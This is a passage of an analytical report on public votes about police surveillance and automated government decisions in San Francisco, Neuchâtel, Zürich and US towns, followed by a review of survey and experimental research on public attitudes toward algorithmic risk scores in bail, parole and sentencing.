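A 2019 San Francisco law banned police from using facial recognition and required public disclosure and debate before they obtained new kinds of surveillance technology, according to KQED. In March 2024 Mayor London Breed asked voters to relax that law through Proposition E. She was running for reelection, and a poll had shown she might lose, according to the news report *San Francisco Voters Pass Measure to Expand Police Powers* (2024).

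Proposition E let San Francisco police use a new surveillance technology for at least a year before the Board of Supervisors, the city's elected legislature, could reject the policy governing it (City and County of San Francisco, 2024). The 2019 law had required police to justify a tool before they obtained it. Under the new rule, officers might come to depend on a technology before supervisors who objected could reject its policy.

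Surveillance was only one part of the measure. San Francisco Public Press' *Proposition E*, a nonpartisan voter guide, described a package of policy changes that would also allow more high-speed chases, let police use drones in pursuits and reduce the number of reports officers had to file after using force. According to Ballotpedia's *San Francisco, California, Proposition E*, the ballot question began with community meetings that police could hold before the Police Commission changed police policies.

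Supporters of San Francisco's Proposition E said it would free police from oversight that caused delays, according to KQED's *Proposition E*. The ACLU of Northern California had stayed neutral on Proposition 25 but strongly opposed this measure. In *Vote No on San Francisco Proposition E*, it warned of "invasive secret surveillance technology" and accused the mayor of exploiting voters' frustration with crime.

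Proposition E passed with 54.1% of the vote, 120,529 to 102,288. The same day, voters rejected Proposition B, which would have increased police staffing only if they later approved a new tax or changed an existing one.

Proposition E, like California's bail law, put several separable questions to a single yes-or-no vote. Someone who wanted police to chase more car thieves also had to accept the year of unapproved surveillance. The measure passed, so bundling does not always defeat a proposal, but the result cannot show that most voters wanted police to test new software without permission. Proposition E also weakened a different kind of human decision from a judge's, because supervisors lost their advance say over which tools police could have. It did not give a machine the power to decide about any particular suspect.

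### Neuchâtel's right to an offline life

Switzerland's cantons, which are similar to states, have their own constitutions, and voters must approve changes to them. Several cantons have considered a right to "digital integrity", which extends the right to physical and mental integrity. Geneva approved one in June 2023, and Neuchâtel did so on November 24, 2024.

The Socialist group in Neuchâtel's parliament proposed the canton's amendment in January 2023. Its draft included a right not to be "monitored, measured, analyzed", which might have given someone grounds to object to a risk score. A parliamentary committee replaced that draft with wording based on Geneva's that omitted the phrase, according to the Grand Conseil de Neuchâtel's *Rapport de la commission législative au Grand Conseil* (2024). The final text protects people against abusive processing of their data and gives them rights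 to digital security, an offline life and being forgotten, which means having old data deleted.

The amendment does not include a right not to be judged by a machine. The committee wrote that the amendment did not directly target artificial intelligence, which could be dealt with separately. The closest provision is the right to an offline life, which the committee interpreted as including a right to deal with a human being in the canton's administration. A resident could use this right to insist on speaking to an official, but it does not cover how the official reaches a decision.

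The committee did not expect the amendment to change any laws in the short term. The amendment binds only public authorities, because federal law governs how companies handle data. The canton's data protection official thought it would draw attention to the problem but would not solve it much better than existing rules. He said he had only 1.8 full-time posts to check every data system run by the canton and its municipalities.

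Voters approved it by 40,817 to 3,789 (91.5% to 8.5%) on a turnout of 32.8%, according to the Canton de Neuchâtel (2024). The cantonal government, which had supported the principle but wanted the details in an ordinary law, was satisfied with the result, according to Courrier Hebdo's *Votation cantonale et fédérale* (2024). The government validated the vote that December.

The 91.5% vote for the amendment is strong evidence that people wanted better protection of their data, which was its purpose according to État de Neuchâtel's easy-to-read voter brochure, *Votation cantonale 24.11.2024* (2024). It is poor evidence of what they thought about automated decisions, because the amendment contains no right to human judgment.

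### Zürich votes on being judged by a machine

Zürich's voters did face that question, after campaigners collected enough signatures for an initiative demanding six rights, including a right not to be judged by a machine. The other five included rights similar to Neuchâtel's, as well as a right not to be monitored, measured and analyzed and a right to protection against the use of data without consent.

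The cantonal government, the Regierungsrat des Kantons Zürich, opposed the initiative in its *Beschluss des Kantonsrates über die kantonale Volksinitiative* (2024). It interpreted the fourth right as covering only decisions that affect someone's fundamental rights and that no human assesses. Under that interpretation, a judge could still consult a risk score. California's Senate Bill 10 would have come closer to breaching the right, because it would have barred anyone from releasing a person labeled high risk before the first court appearance.

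The government argued that existing law already protected people. It was also planning a public register of the algorithmic systems that authorities use and that could affect fundamental rights, which it described as the groundwork for the right that the initiative demanded. The register would let people find out that a system exists, but it would not let them refuse to be judged by that system alone, as the initiative would have.

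Other objections were unrelated to machine judgment. The government warned that the right to an offline life would force authorities to run paper systems alongside digital ones almost everywhere. Universities, for example, would have to let students enroll and register for exams offline. It also thought the initiative raised false hopes, since a canton cannot regulate how private companies use data.

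Parliament wrote a milder counter-proposal with five points. One was that a person, and not an algorithm alone, should "as a rule" make decisions that restrict fundamental rights. Benjamin Krähenmann of the Greens, a leading supporter, described the proposal as stronger than its text when he told parliament that a human should "always" make the final decision, according to Kantonsrat Zürich's *Kantonale Volksinitiative «Für ein Grundrecht auf digitale Integrität»* (2025). Roman Schmid of the right-wing Swiss People's Party opposed both versions because of their cost and because he thought the matter belonged at the federal level.

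Krähenmann noted that more than 90% of voters in Geneva and Neuchâtel had voted yes, and predicted a crushing defeat for the opponents. Zürich's voters rejected both texts on November 30, 2025 (Regierungsrat des Kantons Zürich, *Kantonale Volksabstimmung vom 30. November 2025, Feststellung der Rechtskraft der Ergebnisse*, 2025).

The ballot gave voters more choice than Proposition 25 did. They could vote on the initiative and the counter-proposal separately, and the University of Fribourg's *Kantonale Volksabstimmungen vom 30. November 2025* (2025) lists a third question asking which should take effect if both passed. A voter who found the initiative too strict could still approve the counter-proposal. Zürich's voters did that on affordable housing the same day, rejecting an initiative and accepting parliament's alternative. Their rejection of both digital integrity texts is therefore harder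 to explain by the lack of a moderate option.

Mentioning machines may not be why the Zürich proposals failed. Neuchâtel's text left machines out and won easily, but the cantons also differed in other ways. Neuchâtel's committee had said the amendment required no new spending or staff, while Zürich's government expected its initiative to be expensive. Both Zürich texts also covered several rights at once, so voters who wanted a human decision-maker may have voted "no" because of the paper forms.

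### License plate cameras and the AI initiatives that failed

Zürich's vote appears to be the only public vote in 2025 or 2026 directly about automated decisions by government. None seems to have been about automated decisions by insurers or employers.

California came close to voting on other AI measures. Ballotpedia News' *Five ballot initiatives filed in California to regulate artificial intelligence* reported that the state's voters could be the first in the country to decide on initiatives regulating AI. But an initiative on AI products for children and smartphones in schools did not collect enough signatures, according to Hackeling's (2026) notice to county officials, *County Clerk/Registrar of Voters (CC/ROV) Memorandum #26185*. A second child-safety initiative failed for the same reason in August. The sponsor of a third initiative, on large AI companies, withdrew it in February, according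 to Hackeling's (2026) *County Clerk/Registrar of Voters (CC/ROV) Memorandum #26046*.

Several American towns voted in November 2026 on automated license plate readers, cameras that record passing cars in a database that police can search. In League City, a Houston suburb with 55 of them, the ballot asked whether police should "continue using" the cameras on public roads. The vote was advisory, but the council had already resolved to remove or cover the cameras within 72 hours of certifying a "no". Voters rejected the cameras by 25,436 to 21,673, or 54% to 46%, in the unofficial count (Percival 2026, *Voters in Texas city rejects Flock cameras*). The city began moving to end the program the next day (Spurs 2026, *League City to remove Flock license plate cameras*).

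The elected board of York, Maine, put a ban on the town's four Flock cameras to a vote after a public hearing in which residents worried about privacy and where the data went, according to The Pulse of NH's *Referendum On Flock Cameras In York. Maine*. Voters rejected the cameras, according to *Voters Reject ALPRs and Surveillance Tech at the Ballot Box* (Lipton, 2026), published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which wants to eliminate the technology.

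These votes were mostly about surveillance. A plate reader records where a car was, and an officer decides how to respond. The device does not estimate whether the driver will commit a crime, so a resident could reject the cameras and still accept a risk score in court, or the reverse.

### Data center votes

The largest group of AI-related ballots in November 2026 concerned data centers, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. Voters favored limits in 40 of 41 local contests, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development*, a Ballotpedia newsletter (Bonatesta, 2026). They approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centers, including five complete bans, and defeated 13 that favored them. The true number of contests was probably higher, because Bonatesta lists four in Maine, while O'Connor (2026) counted eight towns there in *8 more Maine towns adopt data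 center bans in lopsided elections*.

The measures dealt with land, electricity and water. In Grove City, Ohio, for example, voters must now approve any development that uses more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts of power or 500,000 gallons of water a day. Several other measures were about zoning, and one required developers who wanted tax incentives to give financial guarantees.

None of this limits what the computers may be used to decide. Police in a town that bans data centers can still buy predictions calculated in another state, and a town can host a data center while forbidding its police to use such predictions. Some voters may have been expressing a general dislike of AI, but a resident enthusiastic about AI could also have voted against a large industrial site nearby.

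### What each vote offered

| Vote | Technology named | Effect of a "yes" | Effect of a "no" | "Yes" vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bellingham, 2021 | Predictive policing, facial recognition | Banned both for the city | City could still adopt them | 57.2% |
| San Francisco, 2024 | Surveillance technology, among other subjects | Police could use new tools before elected officials could reject them | Public debate before police obtained a tool | 54.1% |
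| Neuchâtel, 2024 | None | Right to human contact with the administration | Existing data protection law | 91.5% |
| Zürich initiative, 2025 | "A machine" | Right not to be judged by one | Existing law and a planned register | Rejected |
| Zürich counter-proposal, 2025 | "An algorithm" | A person makes decisions that restrict rights, as a rule | Existing law and a planned register | Rejected |
| League City, 2026 | License plate readers | Police keep the cameras | Council removes or covers them | 46.0% |

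Voters do not seem to respond to police technology consistently. Bellingham and League City voted against it, while San Francisco gave its police more freedom to use it. The San Francisco measure offered faster policing along with the technology, much as the New Jersey and New Mexico amendments offered protection from dangerous defendants. Bellingham's voters had only the technology to consider. This could explain part of the difference, but three cities in three states, voting in different years, are too few to test it.

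Voters did not reliably protect human decisions either. Neuchâtel's voters approved a right to human contact that was vague and would cost little, while Zürich's rejected a package of six rights that included a right to a human decision.

League City's question was the easiest to interpret, because it covered one technology and residents knew what the council would do if they said "no". But the city's cameras do not judge anyone. Zürich's initiative was the closest to a vote on whether a machine may judge a person, but its result is among the hardest to interpret, because a voter could reject it over the cost of paper forms.

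## What surveys and experiments find about algorithms in bail and sentencing

Zürich's voters could not demand a human decision-maker without also voting on paper forms. Researchers can ask about human decision-makers separately, and several teams have done so for parole, bail and sentencing. On average, respondents preferred a human judge, but the strength of that preference depended on the algorithm's accuracy and what they could compare it with.

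### Pew's question about parole

Two years before the vote on Proposition 25, the Pew Research Center asked 4,594 American adults about a program that would compare people seeking parole with others convicted of crimes and assign "a score that helps decide whether they should be released from prison." According to Smith's *Public Attitudes Toward Computer Algorithms* (2018), 56% called this unacceptable and 42% acceptable. Half thought it would be fair to the prisoners, though only one in ten thought it very fair. So at least 8% of adults considered the score fair but did not call it acceptable.

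In 2018, Pew also asked people to explain their answers. Of those who objected, 26% said that people's circumstances differ too much for a program to capture, and 25% said that it ignored people's ability to change or might rely on poor information. Another 12% worried about the lack of human involvement. Only 9% of objectors, or 5% of all adults, raised bias or profiling on their own, though bias was one of the civil rights groups' main arguments against California's law.

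The score's supporters had conflicting reasons, much as the opponents of Proposition 25 later did. Some (9%) liked it because it would give prisoners a second chance, and others (6%) because it would keep dangerous people in prison. Another 13% accepted it as long as it was only one part of the decision.

Pew asked about people already convicted of a crime, so a respondent could accept a score for parole and reject one for bail. The parole score was the most acceptable of the four programs Pew described. Software that screens résumés was acceptable to 41%, software that analyzes videos of job interviews to 32%, and a personal finance score for businesses to 31%.

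### What Allegheny County residents knew

In April and May 2021, researchers surveyed residents of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, one of the counties where Pruss interviewed judges. Only 8% knew of any algorithm that the county or the city of Pittsburgh used to help make decisions, and another 25% were unsure (Lin, Schwanke, Farzan and colleagues, 2023, *The Public Algorithms Survey in Allegheny County*).

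The researchers then showed people a list of local algorithms, including pretrial risk assessment, child welfare screening and predictive policing. Only 34% said they had heard of none. The best known were smart traffic lights (52%) and predictive policing (29%). Some people had probably not thought of a traffic light as an algorithm, and others may have claimed to recognize a name that sounded plausible. Depending on the question, either 8% or 66% of residents could be said to know about local algorithms.

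While 71% agreed that governments should use algorithms in transportation, only 37% agreed that they should use them in criminal justice, the same share as for social services.

Many respondents also worried about transparency (73%) and too little public involvement (65%). But the researchers asked whether people agreed with statements that began "I am concerned", and some people tend to agree with any survey statement. The transparency statement also referred to "black boxes", which poorly describes a tool like the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), whose point system is public.

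The researchers emailed 7,982 people from a university's registry of research volunteers, and 1,566 finished the survey. The researchers weighted the answers to match the county's population, but volunteers may differ from other residents in ways that weighting cannot correct.

### A judge or an algorithm, with error rates

Pew and Lin's team asked people about algorithms without telling them how often the tools, or the judges they might replace, make mistakes. Bansak and Paulson (2024) gave respondents those error rates in *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*. They cite the defeat of Proposition 25 as one sign that the public has been drawn into debates about algorithms.

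Between May and July 2022, researchers surveyed 9,030 American adults from an online panel whose members matched the census on traits such as age, race and income. About half considered pretrial release and the rest bank loans. The pretrial group read about the downsides of jailing people and of releasing them, and learned that some mistakes are unavoidable. They kept only participants who correctly answered two questions about what they had read.

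Each person then saw ten pairs of imaginary decision-makers and chose one from each pair. For 1,567 people in the pretrial group, every pair consisted of a judge and an algorithm that decided alone. A table showed how often defendants committed crimes after each decision-maker wrongly released them. It also showed two false positive rates, the percentages of low-risk white and low-risk minority defendants whom each decision-maker wrongly kept in jail. The researchers drew these figures at random from between 10% and 50%, so the judges and algorithms performed equally well on average.

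People chose the judge about 54% of the time, 7.6 percentage points more often than the algorithm. To be chosen as often as an otherwise identical judge, an algorithm needed a crime rate about 8 points lower. That would be hard for a real tool to achieve. In New Jersey, just under 14% of people released from 2017 to 2019 faced a new indictable charge, so a cut of 8 points would more than halve that rate.

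The preference for judges was stronger among Republicans (12.7 points) than among Democrats (4.5 points). It also varied with people's beliefs about how judges and algorithms perform in reality. About 40% of people thought judges were better at both keeping crime low and treating racial groups equally, and they chose the judge 63% of the time. About 33% thought algorithms were better at both, and they chose the algorithm 56% of the time. Because the researchers asked about these beliefs after the ten choices, some people may have adjusted their beliefs to fit what they had just chosen.

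Error rates affected people's choices for both judges and algorithms. The table gives the estimated effect of each improvement on the chance that people chose a decision-maker.

| Improvement | Gain in chance of being chosen |
|---|---|
| Crime rate 10 points lower | 11 points |
| Minority false positive rate 10 points lower | 8 points |
| White false positive rate 10 points lower | 6 points |
| Gap between the two false positive rates cut from 20 points to zero | 4 points |

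Bansak and Paulson conclude that people cared most about crime, but crime ranks first only when white and minority defendants are counted separately. Cutting the rate at which low-risk people are wrongly jailed by 10 points in both groups would gain 14 points of support, more than a 10-point cut in the crime rate.

Racial equality had the least effect on people's choices. Even removing the largest possible gap, 40 points, would not have made people choose an algorithm as often as an otherwise identical judge. Yet when the researchers asked directly about priorities, more people put equal false positive rates first (26%) than low false positive rates (20%), while 54% chose low crime. People may support equality more in principle than in practice, or they may have given the answer they thought was expected.

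The survey's design may also have lowered the weight respondents gave to equality, because they had to calculate the gap themselves. But people with college degrees and people who spent longer on the survey gave the gap no more weight than others did, so the arithmetic is probably not the main reason the weight was low.

Californians could not have consulted such a table in 2020, because nobody can observe how people in jail would have behaved if judges had released them. Bansak and Paulson acknowledge that credible evidence of better performance is hard to produce. Their results show how people would respond to reliable error rates, not to the disputed figures that campaigns offer.

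### When the score only advises

Bansak and Paulson left out systems in which an algorithm advises a judge, although most courts that use risk scores work that way. *Public Perceptions of Judges’ Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making* (Fine, Berthelot and Marsh, 2025) covers such systems. Its 1,800 participants read short descriptions of judges making bail or sentencing decisions, some relying only on their own expertise and others using varying amounts of AI. Participants generally rated the judges who relied only on expertise as more legitimate, so keeping a judge in charge did not remove the objection to AI.

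*AI and the Erosion of Law's Moral Authority* describes a series of studies with similar results. The more judges and legislators used AI, the less moral authority people gave to the resulting opinion or statute. This suggests that people care about more than who has the final say, since a judge who uses AI a lot still has it.

Other research suggests that people do distinguish between AI that advises and AI that decides. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies, describes more support for AI where it seems to add to human abilities than where it seems to replace human judgment or threaten civil liberties. *Algorithms in the court* (Barysė and Sarel, 2023) cites earlier work in which people distrusted a fully automated judicial process.

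*The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) cites research by the National Center for State Courts and the company Thomson Reuters in which more than 70% of respondents supported AI in auxiliary roles. But auxiliary roles cover many tasks, and someone who supports using AI for court paperwork might oppose using it to help decide who goes to jail.

The evidence suggests that people's comfort declines gradually, rather than dropping at a sharp line, as decisions move from a judge alone to a machine alone. California's Senate Bill 10 would have been hard to place on that scale because its scores were only advice at arraignment but could determine the outcome before then.

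Human oversight can also make decisions less accurate. *Man and machine* (2026) describes a 2019 laboratory study by Green and Chen in which people who saw an algorithm's recommendations predicted better than people who did not, but still much worse than the algorithm. The same paper cites evidence that some real judges outperform the algorithm, so a judge's override can correct an error or introduce one. People who want a judge to have the last word may be choosing less accurate decisions, though they could reasonably want someone to be answerable for those decisions.

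### Opposite results on race

Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about whether Black Americans and other minorities are warier of algorithms in court. Biały and colleagues report that a 2024 study by Kim and Peng found that people were generally averse to AI judges, but that racial and ethnic minorities approved of them more.

| Study | What people judged | Alternative presented | Difference by race |
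|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | Score that helps decide parole | None | 61% of Black, 49% of white and 38% of Hispanic adults called it unfair |
| Lin and colleagues | Government algorithms in criminal justice | None | 17–21% of non-white residents strongly opposed them, compared with 7% of white residents |
| Kim and Peng | AI judge | Human judge | Minorities approved more |
| Fine and colleagues | Judge who uses AI | Judge who relies on expertise | Black participants trusted AI-assisted decisions more than white or Hispanic participants did |

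These findings may conflict because people who read only about an algorithm compare it with an ideal of fair treatment, while people who also read about a judge compare it with the courts they know. Fine and colleagues cite Pew data showing that 84% of Black adults believe courts and law enforcement treat Black people less fairly than white people. Someone with that belief could call a parole score unfair and still prefer it to a judge. That would be reasonable, since in Kentucky most of the racial gap in money bail came from judges who departed from the algorithm's recommendations.

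This explanation is a guess, because the studies also differ in date, sample and wording. It does not account for the results among Hispanic respondents, who were the group least likely to call Pew's parole score unfair but trusted AI-assisted decisions less than Black participants did.

Advocates on both sides of Proposition 25 could have used these results selectively. Opponents could have cited Pew's 61% to argue that Black Americans reject risk scores. Supporters who had a study like Fine's could have replied that Black Americans trust them more than others do. Neither finding shows whether Black voters wanted to replace cash bail with a score, which was the question on California's ballot.

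### What people mean by a fair algorithm

Supporters and critics of risk scores both say they want fairness, but experiments show that people disagree about what fairness requires. For *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) recruited 595 people in the United States through an online research platform. Each participant read about an algorithm that helps courts make bail decisions by scoring defendants on their charges and criminal records.

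The researchers then randomly assigned participants to four groups. The first was told that the algorithm treated people equally whatever their demographic group. The second read about what the researchers call an affirmative algorithm, which was more likely to recommend release for members of groups that have historically faced discrimination than for other defendants with similar charges and records. The third read about a discriminatory algorithm, which favored historically privileged groups. The fourth read nothing about how the algorithm treated different groups.

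Participants rated the equal-treatment algorithm highest for fairness, trust, objectivity and support, followed by the algorithm with no description. They rated the affirmative and discriminatory algorithms lowest, and about equally badly. The type of algorithm explained a large part of the differences in fairness ratings, with a partial eta squared (the share of variation a factor accounts for once other factors are set aside) of 0.24.

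Non-white participants trusted the affirmative algorithm more than white participants did and rated it as fairer. The difference was small (partial eta squared = 0.02), and the two groups did not differ detectably on the other algorithms. In a separate experiment on hiring, liberals supported the affirmative algorithm more than conservatives did, but Lima and colleagues found no significant political split on bail.

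Some participants first read two paragraphs about historical discrimination in bail decisions. Reading them had no significant effect on how anyone rated the algorithms. If the same is true of voters, campaigners could not win support for an affirmative tool just by pointing out past injustice.

Equal treatment is popular, but its supporters might disagree about whether tools like the PSA provide it. The PSA leaves out race, so two defendants with the same charge, age and record get the same score. Critics in California objected that police do not create those records equally, and some supporters might think biased records make equal treatment impossible.

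*Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States* (Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues, 2025) compared support for algorithms that ignore traits such as race with support for algorithms designed to affect different groups equally. Support for the second kind dropped sharply as its accuracy fell further below that of the first. Bansak and Paulson's respondents also gave up little accuracy for equality, which suggests that many Americans want both but will not sacrifice much for equal results.

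Treating groups differently can improve accuracy. The extra point that Pennsylvania's sentencing tool gave men, which the ACLU opposed on principle, made the tool more accurate for women.

### How the alternative changes the answer

Support for a risk score in a poll can vary widely depending on the alternative offered. In the invented electorate used earlier to show how a ballot like Proposition 25 can mislead, 40% of voters rank the score first, 35% rank cash bail first and the score second, and 25% rank a judge's hearing first and the score last. In a poll, 75% of these voters would choose the score over a judge's hearing, but only 40% would choose it over cash bail.

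| Question | Share favoring the score |
|---|---|
| Do you prefer a score or cash bail? | 40% |
| Do you prefer a score or a hearing without one? | 75% |
| Is a score acceptable? (people accept only their first choice) | 40% |
| Is a score acceptable? (people accept their first two choices) | 75% |

Voters in this electorate keep the same preferences from one question to the next. A bail company could truthfully report that 60% prefer cash bail to the score, and the score's developer could truthfully report that 75% prefer the score to a hearing without it. The last two rows show why a question that names no alternative, like Pew's, is the hardest to interpret. Each respondent decides privately what "acceptable" means and what the score would replace.

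One 42-year-old man told Pew that the score had flaws but that "the current alternative of letting people decide is far more flawed." He chose that comparison himself, and another respondent might have imagined a caring parole board and given the opposite answer. Lin and colleagues contrast Pew's findings with a Dutch survey in which people often considered automated decision-making fairer than human decision-makers. The surveys differed in their questions as well as their countries, since Pew did not ask respondents to rate a human alternative.

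Pollsters in 2019 asked people whether to keep or repeal Senate Bill 10, so the results could not show whether the law's supporters liked the risk score or merely disliked cash bail. They could have found out by asking some people to compare a score with cash bail and others to compare a score with a hearing.

Wording also affects the answers. Pew described a "criminal risk assessment", Fine and colleagues described AI, and Bansak and Paulson wrote of algorithms. The PSA is a risk assessment, a short sum that anyone can check, so "AI" describes it poorly and "algorithm" may suggest something more complicated. Pew, Lin's team, and Bansak and Paulson also collected their answers before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Respondents who read "AI" are now more likely to think of a chatbot, so the same question could measure something else.

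Bansak and Paulson found that who built the algorithm and where it was used had little effect on people's choices. They told some respondents that university researchers had built it and others that a private company had, and they set the decisions either in the respondent's own area or in a large city. Private involvement may have mattered more to Californians who disliked the technology money behind Proposition 25, because a named donor in a campaign is more vivid than a label in a survey.

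### An hour of discussion

People answer even a well-worded survey question before they have had time to think. A citizens' jury tries to correct this by having a varied group of residents hear from experts and discuss the evidence before giving a verdict. Pierson (2017), in *Demographics and discussion influence views on algorithmic fairness*, ran a much smaller exercise with 87 students in two undergraduate computer science classes.

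Before class, the students read an article by the news organization ProPublica about COMPAS, a risk tool that wrongly labeled Black defendants high risk more often than white ones. They answered survey questions on a scale from 1 to 7, attended an hour-long lecture by Pierson with time for discussion, and then answered the same questions again.

| Question | Men, before | Men, after | Women, before | Women, after |
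|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use algorithms instead of judges to predict new crimes? | 3.6 | 4.6 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| Reduce racial disparities even if accuracy falls? | 4.4 | 4.4 | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| Let companies keep the algorithms secret? | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Is COMPAS unfair? | 5.3 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 4.9 |

The class's average answer on using algorithms rose from about 3.4 to 4.4, from leaning against them to leaning slightly in favor. The lecture persuaded students that judges have the same problems as algorithms and can also make worse, less consistent predictions, a comparison the article had not emphasized. Several students said they were more open to algorithms in criminal justice as long as the tools were transparent.

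The students' views on racial disparities and on COMPAS barely changed after the discussion. Pierson suggests it may be easier to change people's minds about which predictions are more accurate than about which definition of fairness is best. The students' answers about COMPAS were slightly more spread out afterward, and the differences between men and women did not consistently shrink.

The results are weak evidence of what a citizens' jury would decide. Three-quarters of the students were men, most studied computer science, and Pierson both lectured them and wrote the survey. In the question about judges, the students also read that there was evidence that programs could predict more accurately. No comparison class took the survey twice without the lecture, so some students may have given the answer they thought Pierson wanted. A jury on risk scores would also need to hear from people who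 had been jailed or released because of one.

### What these opinions are worth

Skeptics can argue that officials should not give opinions like these much weight. Only 8% of Allegheny County's respondents said they knew of a local government algorithm, and an hour's lecture moved a class from mild opposition to mild support. Many of Bansak and Paulson's respondents chose between judges and algorithms partly based on how well they believed each performs. Those beliefs can be wrong, and evidence is a better guide to performance than a poll.

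The government is partly responsible for the public's ignorance, because Pittsburgh and Allegheny County had been building algorithms into their services for years and most residents did not know. Some people with experience of these systems also opposed them. People who dealt with local government agencies were 2.8 times as likely to know about the algorithms. Non-white residents were 1.87 times as likely as white residents to know, and two to three times as likely to strongly oppose their use. These figures do not prove that knowing about the algorithms led people to oppose them, since the non-white residents who knew may not be the ones who were opposed.

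Another reason to take the survey answers seriously, Pierson argues, is that people can vote against a politician whose decisions hurt them but often have no similar remedy when an algorithm harms them. The people who design algorithms also differ from the public. In Pierson's surveys, women were more likely than men to give up accuracy to avoid racial disparities, and most computer scientists are men.

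How much weight an opinion deserves also depends on the question. A validation study is a better way than a survey to find out whether the PSA predicts missed hearings more accurately than a judge, since that is a question of fact. But the choice of a cut-off on a release grid depends on values, and experts have no special authority over it. A county could use Bansak and Paulson's method to help make that choice, by showing residents the likely results of two cut-offs and asking them to choose one.

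Researchers who measure how legitimate a judge seems are measuring something narrower than democratic legitimacy. Democratic legitimacy is supposed to give people a reason to accept decisions that go against them, but Fine and colleagues note earlier research in which people were more likely to see algorithmic tools as legitimate when the outcome was favorable. Pew's report described parole as remote from many respondents' lives, so a national average mostly reflects the views of people whom no such tool will ever score.
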